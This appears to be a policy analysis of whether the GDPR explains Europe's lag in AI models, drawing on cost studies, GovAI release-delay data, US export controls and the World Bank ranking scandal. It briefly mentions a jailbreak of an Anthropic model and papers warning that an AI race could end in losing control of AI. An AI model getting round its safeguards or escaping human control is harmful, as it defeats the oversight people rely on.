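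Amazon would gain from lighter data rules, and a sponsor can influence a review through the choice of studies and interviewees. Decarolis and Firullo's recommendations are nevertheless milder than Draghi's. They want more consistent guidance and simpler certification, and prefer not to reopen the GDPR for major changes. Amazon's interest deserves attention when they discuss company size, for example. They report that many small firms escape the law in practice while large ones bear its full cost, and their interviews suggest that the rules themselves should not differ by size. Demirer, whose data show a heavier burden on small firms, told Walsh that policymakers might consider exempting them.

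### Older handicaps

Difference-in-differences is designed to exclude the gap that existed before the rule, which was 20 of the 26 units in the example above. Most rival explanations of Europe's position concern that older gap. Bradford sets them out in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, which Abiri summarises. She accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on small firms, but attributes far more of the transatlantic difference to Europe's shallow and nationally divided capital markets, bankruptcy rules that punish founders who fail, immigration policy that keeps out talent, and inflexible labour markets that make it harder for companies to change course.

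The timing supports Bradford's argument, since Europe had few large technology companies well before 2018. The history of privacy software supports it too. The GDPR created a market for programs that track consent and map a company's data, and several firms in it grew to be worth more than a billion dollars, but most of the leading ones are American. Martin and a co-author attribute this to Europe's fragmented markets, weak demand and weak venture capital sector.

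But the explanations overlap, because if American investors withdrew from Europe over the GDPR, part of the shortage of capital is an effect of regulation. Bradford also compares causes without measuring them in a common unit. Nobody has estimated how many more technology companies Europe would have with American bankruptcy law, so "far more" is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

Most of Draghi's Brussels speech is about causes other than data law. He says that power makes up as much as 40% of a data centre's operating costs. If European industrial electricity costs twice as much as American, a data centre at that upper limit would save 20% of its operating costs by paying the American price. That is far more than the 0.6% that the GDPR adds to a software firm's costs, though the two percentages are shares of different costs. Energy is a limited explanation, however. European gas became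 so expensive mainly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, too late to explain a gap in 2020, and a French company can train its model on a rented American server.

Slow adoption of AI is another possible explanation. Only about 10% of European manufacturers used AI in 2024, and between 13% and 21% of small and medium-sized firms did. With fewer customers at home, a European AI company has less reason to build models and less income to pay for them. But slow adoption may itself be partly an effect of the GDPR, since the BitKom surveys suggest that data protection is one reason firms hesitate to use AI.

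Talent links several of these causes because researchers move between countries. Abiri notes that 47% of leading AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and many of them work elsewhere. Countries compete for these researchers with salaries, visas and access to computing power. Data law may influence where a company puts its laboratory, but the GDPR studies don't measure this.

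### The claim that regulation costs little

Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. He uses the term "low drag assumption" for the belief that safety rules seriously slow innovation, so that deregulation would remove a great deal of drag. None of his main evidence comes from the GDPR, and much of it supports a narrower claim.

He cites the sandbox of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a scheme in which the regulator lets firms test new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that entered it raised 15% more money. But the comparison is with the authority's ordinary procedure, which had therefore been delaying firms. Investors may also have been responding partly to the authority's selection of promising firms. He also cites IBM, which cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use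 after adopting industry standards on where data comes from. But IBM chose those standards, and the results of a rule that a company adopts to save time are poor evidence about rules that companies oppose.

His example from medicine is the FDA, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after the 1992 user fee law and later reforms, while approvals rose. This is good evidence that a regulator with enough staff and a deadline can work faster without abandoning its standards. It does not show that the standards had no drawbacks, and the comparison with British drug research suggested that they had some.

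Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses and pushed many small banks out of some kinds of lending. He reports that China's security review delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, as evidence that Chinese companies face strict rules too. Elsewhere he argues that technological leads in AI last only months, which would make a six-month delay significant.

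The GDPR studies support Abiri on production costs, where the effect is well under 1%. They contradict him on venture investment and, more weakly, on radical innovation. The benefits he would expect Europe to gain from good rules have mostly gone to American sellers of compliance software. His more modest conclusion, that a rule's design matters more than its existence, fits this evidence better. Martin and von Grafenstein complain mainly about vague principles and inconsistent authorities, which lawmakers could fix without giving up privacy protection.

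### From firms' costs to frontier models

The best-supported effects of the GDPR are slower growth in data storage, a rise of less than 1% in production costs, and a larger but less certain loss of venture investment. None of the researchers counted AI models. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be if their results also applied to the 40 American and three European notable models of 2024.

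On the generous assumption that every 1% rise in production costs reduces output by 5%, the 0.6% increase for software firms would have reduced Europe's model count by about 3%. Without the GDPR, Europe would have had 3.1 models instead of three. The patent study implies a similarly small effect. Undoing a 1.1% fall would add about 40 patents to Europe's 3,900 in 2024, when the gap to the United States was 12,000.

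The venture studies are consistent with a much bigger effect. If the GDPR cut the number of deals by 25% and their average size by 33.8%, the highest estimates for each, it roughly halved total investment (0.75 × 0.662 ≈ 0.50). If the number of notable models were proportional to investment, Europe would have had six without the law, and the American lead would have been about seven to one instead of thirteen to one. That would be a serious loss for Europe, but other causes would still account for 34 of the 37 models in the gap.

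A proportional estimate is unreliable, however, because one company, Mistral, made all three European models. The GDPR could have lowered the count by far more than any average suggests if it discouraged the founders of one similar company, or not at all if it discouraged only firms that would never have trained a large model. The studies also end before developers began collecting web text on today's scale, so they cannot test Draghi's point about legal uncertainty over training data. Nor do they bear on the late release of some models in Europe, which concerns where a product is sold more than who builds it.

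Repeating the cloud study with national model counts would not show whether the GDPR slowed European firms. That kind of study needs many units and a steady trend before the rule. Europe's count, which fell suddenly between two editions of the AI Index, provides neither.

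## AI models released late or not at all in Europe

Release dates allow a closer comparison than national totals because a company can release the same model in the United States one day and in Europe months later, or never. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of these releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%.

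About nine releases in ten therefore reached the EU on time, and the late ones were rarely the best available. The researchers checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from benchmark results. The UK never waited for the model that led the index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model was in the lead, but developers there could use it through the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, as soon as Americans could.

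Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

Delays became less common, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either market. GovAI's researchers suggest that the companies had grown from research laboratories into businesses with compliance staff and a stronger reason to sell everywhere. They add that European regulators had by then clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots. The eight-year average of 11% therefore overstates the delays Europeans faced by 2026.

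### How the researchers assigned causes

The researchers list 68 delays and non-releases. This is close to the sum of 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26), so a model that was late or missing in both markets seems to count twice. They attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, leaving three in neither group.

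They worked from public sources and call the attributions tentative. Most of what the public knows about a late product comes from the company that delayed it, so the attributions can overstate or understate the role of regulation. A company short of computing power has little reason to announce it, and blaming a regulator does it no harm. But a company may also leave Europe off its list of supported countries on its lawyers' advice and never explain why. Nobody outside the companies can say which bias is larger.

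If regulation was the main cause of the same share of cases in both markets, it accounted for about 34 late or missing releases in the EU, or 9% of the total. If the researchers were wrong about half of those, the figure would be 17, a little under 5%, and regulation would still have kept some models from Europeans.

The UK kept the GDPR's text almost unchanged when it left the EU, so the wording of the law can't explain why the EU's rate is four points higher than the UK's, a difference of about 15 releases. The researchers attribute the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to training and running language models. Language may also account for some of it, since a product that works only in English is ready for Britain but not for most of the EU.

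Case-by-case attribution is a weaker method than difference-in-differences, but researchers have little choice when studying the GDPR. The regulation began to apply in May 2018, one month before the first release in the data, so there is no earlier period to compare.

### Why the GDPR stands out

GovAI's researchers identify data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially when a company trains a model on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, perhaps partly because a face or a voice identifies a person more easily than most sentences do.

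The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases, but their data could hardly have shown a delay, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the 96 months and the Commission could not enforce them in any. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

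Companies were linking delays to the AI Act well before it imposed any duties. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reviewed several late products and noted a different law in each case: the GDPR for Meta, the AI Act for OpenAI and the Digital Markets Act for Apple. The Digital Markets Act regulates the largest online platforms. A company may sensibly design a product for a law that is about to apply. But such a delay comes from uncertainty about what the law will require, and clear guidance might end it without changing the law.

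### After enforcement began

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information. Companies do not need its permission to launch a model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the EU had no check on that model before its release in September, and that the American review was voluntary.

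Four months of enforcement is too short for a firm verdict, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give an early indication.

| Product | Launch in 2026 | Availability in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Computer History, which records a user's activity on a Mac | 13 August | Pro subscribers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK got it on 20 August |
| Dots, agents that work continuously and act through a user's connected apps | 29 September | Not for Pro subscribers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK at launch |
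| GPT-6 in the ChatGPT chat window | 7 October | Global rollout to paying users began the same day |

(The European Economic Area, or EEA, is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.)

OpenAI released the new model everywhere at once. It held back products that record what people do or act on their behalf from the EU, Switzerland and the UK, and gave no reasons. The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it does not apply in Switzerland or the UK. Data protection is a better fit, since both countries have laws similar to the GDPR, although OpenAI may group the three for convenience. The company had already excluded the same places in July, before enforcement of the AI Act began, when it let more subscribers publish websites made with ChatGPT.

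Other absences are weak evidence about the effect of European law. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, only in the United States in September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). That left out Japan and Australia as well as Europe. OpenAI also limited its health and personal finance features to American users. Companies often launch first in their home country, where they know the hospitals, banks and laws.

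GovAI counts model releases, so a repeat of the study might record no delay for any of these products. Supporters of looser rules can fairly point to this gap. As companies put more effort into agents, which need access to email, calendars and browsing history, Europeans could get every new model on the first day and still wait for the most useful products built on it.

### American limits on access

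The limits Europeans did face in 2026 came largely from the United States. GovAI's researchers note that companies gave several models only to selected organisations, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that most of the companies Anthropic had chosen were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. European banks and governments could not use Mythos to test their defences.

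On 12 June the US Commerce Department went further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web (2026), officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, but Anthropic considered it too narrow to justify the order.

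Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 went back only to approved American government bodies and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access despite Anthropic's invitation (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). OpenAI was also limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. It said this should not become normal practice, in a statement quoted by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American software and so gains from worries about access to it.

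GovAI's researchers conclude that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Their measure compares Europe with the United States, so even a later edition would miss the clearest example of this. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, European customers lost access for nearly three weeks, but the comparison would show no delay because Americans lost it too.

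Export controls are also rules that a government imposes on AI companies. If late releases prove that Europe over-regulates, then the order of June 2026 counts against the United States. Reforming the GDPR would not have shortened that order.

### Using models and making them

Whether Europeans can use a model at launch is separate from whether Europeans made it. Draghi's 40 and three count models made, so late launches do not affect them. GovAI's 11% would have been the same if Mistral had released twice as many models, because all four companies in the study are American.

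The two lags also have different remedies. Clearer guidance on training data could bring Meta's models to Europe sooner, but it would do little about Europe's shortage of capital and computing power. *The Frontier AI Scale-Up Problem* (Roupakia, 2026) cites published estimates that the EU attracts 6% of the world's venture capital for AI, and that Europe has about 5% of global AI computing power, compared with 75% in the United States. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lists a unified European capital market first among its urgent recommendations because European companies struggle to raise as much money as the most advanced models require.

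The lags can still affect each other. Meta lets developers download its Llama models free and adapt them, so a start-up that cannot use the newest Llama may have to build on a weaker model. Uncertainty about data law may also be a bigger problem for European model makers than for American ones, because Meta can leave out the EU and release its models elsewhere, while Mistral has to obey EU law at home. Supporters of looser rules could emphasize this difference more, but GovAI's data can't test it because they include no European company.

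Even if Europe received every American model on the day of its release, and so scored perfectly on GovAI's measure, a foreign government could still cut off its access overnight. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that European companies, agencies and researchers depend on open models from American and Chinese laboratories but have very little influence over them. IAPP reported that members of the European Parliament raised this dependence with an Anthropic representative at a hearing after the June cutoff.

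### Companies control the count

A company that wants a rule changed can withhold a product from Europe and then cite its absence as evidence against the rule. The company decides when to launch and usually gives the only explanation for a delay. A few companies also dominate the national model counts, but they have little reason to build fewer models to make a point about European law.

The most discussed case is Meta's. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images and sound as well as text, but not in the EU, because regulation there was "unpredictable". Axios' *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU* reported that the decision also covered later multimodal models. The AI Act was about to enter into force, but the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators* traced the dispute to the GDPR, under which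 European data authorities had told Meta that training on its users' posts might be illegal. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta would still release the model in the UK, although the law there was similar.

Meta probably faced a real legal risk. GDPR fines can be very large, and Meta owns the social networks whose data were in dispute. That ownership may also explain why its rate of delays was the highest of the four. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta had also withdrawn AI products in Brazil after that country's data protection authority rejected part of its policy. According to the same article, Meta did release its new text-only Llama 3.1 in the EU, so it was not boycotting the market.

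But Meta also had something to gain from publicity, and it lost little income by withholding Llama, which it gave away. A company that stops selling a subscription loses income at once, which makes its complaint more believable. Meta also ruled out future models before regulators could have examined them, which looks more like pressure than legal caution about a particular product.

Two months later, in September 2024, Meta and other companies, including the European firms Spotify and Ericsson, signed an open letter asking the EU for quick and consistent decisions on which European data they could use to train AI. They warned that Europe would fall further behind without such decisions. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* called the letter "a pressure campaign with few specifics" and suggested that Meta mainly wanted to train Llama on Facebook and Instagram posts. That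 may be so, but the European signatories had no such posts at stake. Their complaint that nobody could tell them what the law allowed matches what GovAI's researchers later concluded about slow guidance in the EU.

Many of the delayed products later reached Europe. Meta brought its AI assistant to 41 European countries in March 2025, with fewer features than in the United States (The Decoder, *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*), and complained that this had "taken longer than we would have liked" (Maginative, *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*). OpenAI opened its web-browsing agent Operator to EU users on 13 March 2025, three weeks after the UK (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries*, 2025). Apple had held back its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act, and the EU's competition commissioner,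 Margrethe Vestager, strongly criticised the decision (Silicon UK, *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*). Apple later offered the features to Mac users in the EU. Lagercrantz, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, expects most companies to give in because the European market is too lucrative to ignore.

The companies launched even though the laws they had blamed were not repealed, so they probably spent some of the delay adapting their products or finding out whether the EU would yield. Adapting can also benefit users. Lagercrantz reports that Google agreed to improve transparency and user protection for its AI models in Europe, and thinks Europeans may end up with safer products. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer who works with noyb, told Euronews that people do not generally expect companies to train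 AI on their public posts. She thinks a company that waits until it has settled that question is obeying the law as intended. GovAI counted the days lost but not what users gained from the changes.

Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design and apply AI rules. That is reasonable, since people lose out when a model they would have used arrives late. But the more weight lawmakers give to delays, the more a company gains by delaying and blaming the law. Regulators could limit this by asking any company that blames a law for a delay to name the provision, the question it asked the authority and the date of the answer. Outsiders could then tell whether the company waited months for a reply or never asked.

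## How a ranking can change a rule, and how to tell that it did

A company that blames the law for a late release gains from doing so only if lawmakers respond, and the same is true of anyone who quotes a national count. A politician who cites a count and then votes for a looser rule may have been persuaded by it, or may have wanted the looser rule for years. The best evidence on whether rankings change laws comes from business regulation. The World Bank ranked countries for well over a decade by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and researchers studied how governments responded.

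### Four routes from a number to a law

A ranking can draw officials' attention to a problem. A minister who has never thought about company registration may ask for a briefing after learning that the country ranks 120th on it. Officials can only work on a few problems at a time, so this attention can matter even if nobody's opinion changes.

Opponents and journalists can use a number to shame officials in front of their rivals. A 27-day wait to register a company may seem normal until people hear that it takes one day in a neighbouring country.

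A politician who already wants to deregulate can use a ranking as cover, because deregulation looks less like a favour to business when an outside body has placed the country near the bottom. The ranking may win over colleagues, so it can affect the law even when the politician picked it as an excuse.

Lobbyists for firms that disagree about much else can all repeat the same figure from a ranking, and an official who hears it from five of them may think it comes from five independent sources.

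### The Ease of Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report first appeared in 2003. Bank staff asked lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders how long it took and how much it cost to do things such as start a company or get a building permit in a country's largest city. According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a study by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, measures on which less is better made up 62.5% of the final score. The index therefore treated rules mainly as a burden. When unions and the International Labour Organization objected that it ignored workers, the Bank removed labour rules from the score.

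The Bank ranked countries to influence them. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win", a remark that opens *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019), the main study of the index's effects. Within a year of the first ranking, governments including those of Algeria, Malawi and Mali had asked the Bank how to improve their position. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government by decree to raise the country from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018.

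By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, while the others made 1.2. Countries with committees rose 11 places over the period and the rest fell 13. The two groups had similar incomes, growth rates and starting ranks. But a government that is keen to deregulate will probably set up a committee and pass reforms. The researchers did not know when each committee began, so they could not check whether the reforms sped up afterwards.

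They also tested the effect of the ranking itself. They looked for a break in 2006, when the full ranking appeared, in four measures of how hard it is to start a business in 134 countries. They controlled for each measure's level the year before and for factors such as national income, growth and World Bank loans. The estimates below are converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Burden of starting a business | Change from 2006, ignoring any earlier trend | Change from 2006, allowing for a steady trend |
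|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −9.7% | 0.0% |
| Cost | −10.9% | −5.1% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| Days | −8.2% | −3.2% |

The last column is the fairer test, because governments were already cutting these burdens. There, only the falls in cost and procedures are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. These are single-year effects, but each year's level depends heavily on the previous year's, so a lasting effect of this size would build up to about 15% for cost and 9% for procedures.

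The test could understate or overstate the ranking's effect. The Bank had put its data online in 2002 and named the best and worst countries in 2005, so some governments may have reacted before 2006, which would hide part of the effect. The Bank also ranked every country at once, which left no unranked group for comparison, so anything else that encouraged deregulation worldwide from 2006 would look like an effect of the ranking.

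### What a bad rank does to opinion

Governments said they wanted a better rank to attract investors, so Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment on 150 American investment professionals. Each read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging market. The researchers had taken the facts from India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third read nothing about its rank. All the participants then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, from one to seven.

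Investors who saw rank 30 scored the country 1.13 points higher than those who saw rank 130. Those who saw no rank scored it 0.98 points higher than the rank-130 group, but that gap shrank to 0.59 and was only marginally significant after controlling for the investors' jobs and experience. Compared with showing no rank, showing the bad rank lowered scores, while showing the good one hardly raised them. If politicians react similarly, claims that their country is behind should influence them more than claims that it is ahead, but investors choosing where to put money are a poor stand-in for legislators.

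A second experiment is closer to the way speakers use AI counts. The researchers told members of the Indian public that their country ranked 130th and varied only what they said about China's rank. Indians who read that China ranked high attached more importance to their own country's position and gave higher priority to improving the business climate.

### India's list of reforms

Narendra Modi campaigned on India's poor rank before he became prime minister in 2014, then promised to reach 50th place and later 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the responsible department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost item by item. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's states, and Modi's finance minister used Bihar's 21st place to attack that state's leader before an election. When growth fell to a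 three-year low, Modi gave a major speech about India's 30-place rise.

Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi "would have been a reformer regardless", but they claim that the ranking shaped which reforms he chose. The 46 proposals are good evidence for this, because a government that drew up its own list of Indian firms' problems would be unlikely to produce the same list as the Bank. The Independent Evaluation Group reports that Indian firms and other stakeholders named weak infrastructure, land and labour among their worst problems, none of which the ranking covered.

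The evaluators counted 2,960 reforms in 184 economies over the ranking's last decade and called the indicators "powerful motivators". They had much less success linking higher scores to growth, jobs, trade or foreign investment. In one country that had streamlined its building permits, businesses said that approval still required a meeting with an official who expected a bribe. So a ranking can change laws without producing the results people promise when they cite it.

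### How the ranking ended

In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining about China's 78th place in the Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. The draft of the next edition put China 85th. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers at a firm the Bank hired, WilmerHale, describe what followed in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They reviewed some 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

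Aides to the Bank's president asked how China would rank if its score included Hong Kong's data, and the answer was 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons and, the lawyers concluded, pressed for another solution. Staff looked for figures on which experts could reasonably differ and changed three of them. China's score rose by less than one point out of 100, and its rank returned to 78th. Georgieva, who by 2021 led the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

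For the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country, and refused to count three of Azerbaijan's reforms. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the report scored. Machen and colleagues warned that such contracts could look like "a pay-to-play scheme". Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank paused the report. The World Bank (2021) announced on 16 September 2021 that it would discontinue the report.

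### From business rules to AI counts

Some of this applies to AI counts, which are also annual, simple and published by a respected institution. Small changes can move a country a long way in either kind of ranking. Less than a point made a difference of seven places for China in the Bank's ranking, and Europe's model count depends on a release or two from Mistral. Targets also encourage people to raise the number for its own sake, as Chinese local governments did when they paid for patents. Stanford HAI does not lend to governments, so it does not have the Bank's conflict of interest. But a country that cared enough about its rank could still complain to the people who decide which models are notable.

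The biggest difference is that the Bank scored the rules themselves, so a government that shortened company registration could expect a better score, whereas deleting an article of the GDPR adds nothing to Epoch AI's list. The Bank also told governments what to change. Of the ten countries its evaluators studied closely, eight had received a memorandum of legal changes that would raise their scores, and the other two had received a similar table. No AI count comes with such a list. The 40-to-three gap could support cheaper electricity, public computing centres or easier visas just as well as a looser privacy law.

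Somebody therefore has to add the claim that regulation caused the gap, and whoever adds it has more influence over the remedy than whoever made the count. The ranking's influence is also harder to detect. Researchers could compare India's 46 proposals with the Bank's indicators, but an AI count has no list of reforms to compare with a bill.

### The race with China

In the United States, the idea of a race usually supplies the missing step. If AI is a contest that one country will win, anything that slows American companies helps China, and nobody has to show how much a particular rule slows them. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

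Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how tech companies have used the idea of a race with China in lobbying. It dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technology such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules.

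Opponents of state AI laws also tell the race story in similar words. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and help China surge ahead. In the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, a lobbyist quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The resemblance suggests that the two drew on the same talking points, but it does not show that any legislator believed them. Neither statement contains a count, so evidence that the race story changed a vote would not be evidence that a ranking did.

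Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, attacked the race story in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors on a later paper, quotes his view that the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage is a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. In support, the article notes that China's main AI plan, which is about spreading AI through the economy, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Chinese labs also spend far less than American ones. However, China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, and several Chinese companies say they are pursuing it. The evidence counts against a state-led sprint to AGI more than against ordinary commercial rivalry, which the model counts and quality tests plainly show. Transformer discloses that its main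 funder also backed some of the organisations whose influence the article describes.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned as early as 2018, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, that race rhetoric could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call AI "a technology that escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They argue that rival governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, which makes a war through miscalculation more likely. They also think that racing could lead people to lose control of AI altogether.

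A supporter of the race story can accept much of this and still believe that the country with the better AI will have the stronger economy and army, but people have used that belief to justify opposite policies. President Biden's officials used it to justify restricting exports of advanced chips to China. President Trump's officials used it to justify removing domestic rules, and some of them argued that China should run its AI on American chips. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and Nvidia, which sells the chips, wanted looser ones, and both appealed to the need to win. The belief therefore does not settle what to do about regulation, and it cannot by itself explain why a government chose one policy over another. It may explain why AI became a political priority at all, although ChatGPT's arrival in 2022 would have made it one anyway.

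### Persuaded, or already decided

A statistic in a speech is weak evidence that it changed the speaker's mind, because people also quote figures just to convince others. Suppose a count persuaded half of the politicians who loosened a rule, and the other half had already decided to loosen it. If 90% of each group quote the count, a politician who quotes it still has a 50% chance of having been persuaded by it. If 90% of the persuaded group but only 60% of the other group quote it, that chance rises to 60%.

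A private memo from before the decision, in which the politician switches sides and gives the count as the reason, would be much more informative. If one in five persuaded politicians leaves such a memo, and only one in a hundred of the others does, finding one raises the chance that the count persuaded the politician from 50% to about 95%. Not finding one lowers it only to about 45%, because most persuaded politicians leave no such memo. Four tests look for this kind of evidence.

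**The figure appears in the decision's own documents.** Putin's decree clearly meets this test because it names the ranking and the positions in it that Russia was to reach. So does an Indonesian regulation that, in the responsible minister's words, "was made to respond to a survey by the World Bank". A mention in a bill's introduction is weaker evidence than one in the analysis officials used to choose between options, since staff often add statistics to an introduction after ministers have settled the policy.

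**The decision must come after the figure.** President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, but R1 cannot have been the reason for the revocation. With annual counts, this order of events can easily be a coincidence, because every decision comes after some edition of the AI Index. The relevant date is when officials first took their position, which may be years before the vote.

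**Decision-makers who met lobbyists citing the figure changed their positions more.** Researchers could compare members of a parliament who met these lobbyists with members who did not, and measure how far each group's position changed, as difference-in-differences does for firms. Lobbyists tend to visit people who are open to persuasion, so even a clear difference might reflect whom they chose to see. Random assignment solves that problem, which is why the experiments on investors and on the Indian public are more informative than their small scale suggests. To test AI counts the same way, researchers could tell half of a group of officials that the US made 40 notable models and Europe three, tell the other half how close the best models are in quality, and ask them all which rules they would change.

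**No other cause explains the change as well.** A change of government, pressure from a trading partner, a budget crisis or a lobbying campaign can each loosen a rule without a ranking. Seidman ran into this difficulty when he tried to explain why the FDA had sped up its reviews after the drug-lag dispute. This test is the hardest to pass, and for most single decisions nobody can settle it completely.

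The tests can also miss an effect. A leader who uses a count to justify a decision already made will fail the second test, but colleagues whose votes passed the law may still have been persuaded by the count. To find that effect, researchers have to look at the undecided colleagues, who seldom give speeches about how they decided.

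## GDPR enforcement and reform under the competitiveness argument

Talk of falling behind could weaken the GDPR by leading data protection authorities to enforce it less strictly or by leading the EU to amend it. Each effect needs its own evidence, because different bodies make the decisions. The authorities are legally independent of governments and decide case by case. An amendment needs a proposal from the Commission and then agreement between the Council, where national governments vote, and the European Parliament.

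### Fines since 2021

The law firm DLA Piper totals the GDPR fines that authorities announce in each year starting on 28 January. Its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) gives a total of about €1.2 billion for the latest year, and the 2025 edition gives the same figure for the year before. The totals for 2021 to 2023 are from earlier editions.

| Year from 28 January | All fines | Largest fine | Total without it |
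|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €1.1bn | Amazon, €746m | €0.4bn |
| 2022 | €1.6bn | Meta (Instagram), €405m | €1.2bn |
| 2023 | €1.8bn | Meta (Facebook), €1.2bn | €0.6bn |
| 2024 | €1.2bn | LinkedIn, €310m | €0.9bn |
| 2025 | €1.2bn | TikTok, €530m | €0.7bn |

Draghi published his report in September 2024, and GDPR fines that year were a third lower than the year before. A single large fine in 2023 explains the drop, rather than authorities becoming more lenient. Without the largest fine in each year, the 2024 total was higher than the 2023 one.

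The 2025 total also depends on a few decisions. Ireland's running total rose by about €540 million that year, nearly all of it from the fine on TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China. France's must have risen by at least €350 million, because it overtook Luxembourg's. DLA Piper cannot always separate French GDPR fines from those under other privacy laws, such as cookie rules. The two increases make up about three-quarters of the year's fines.

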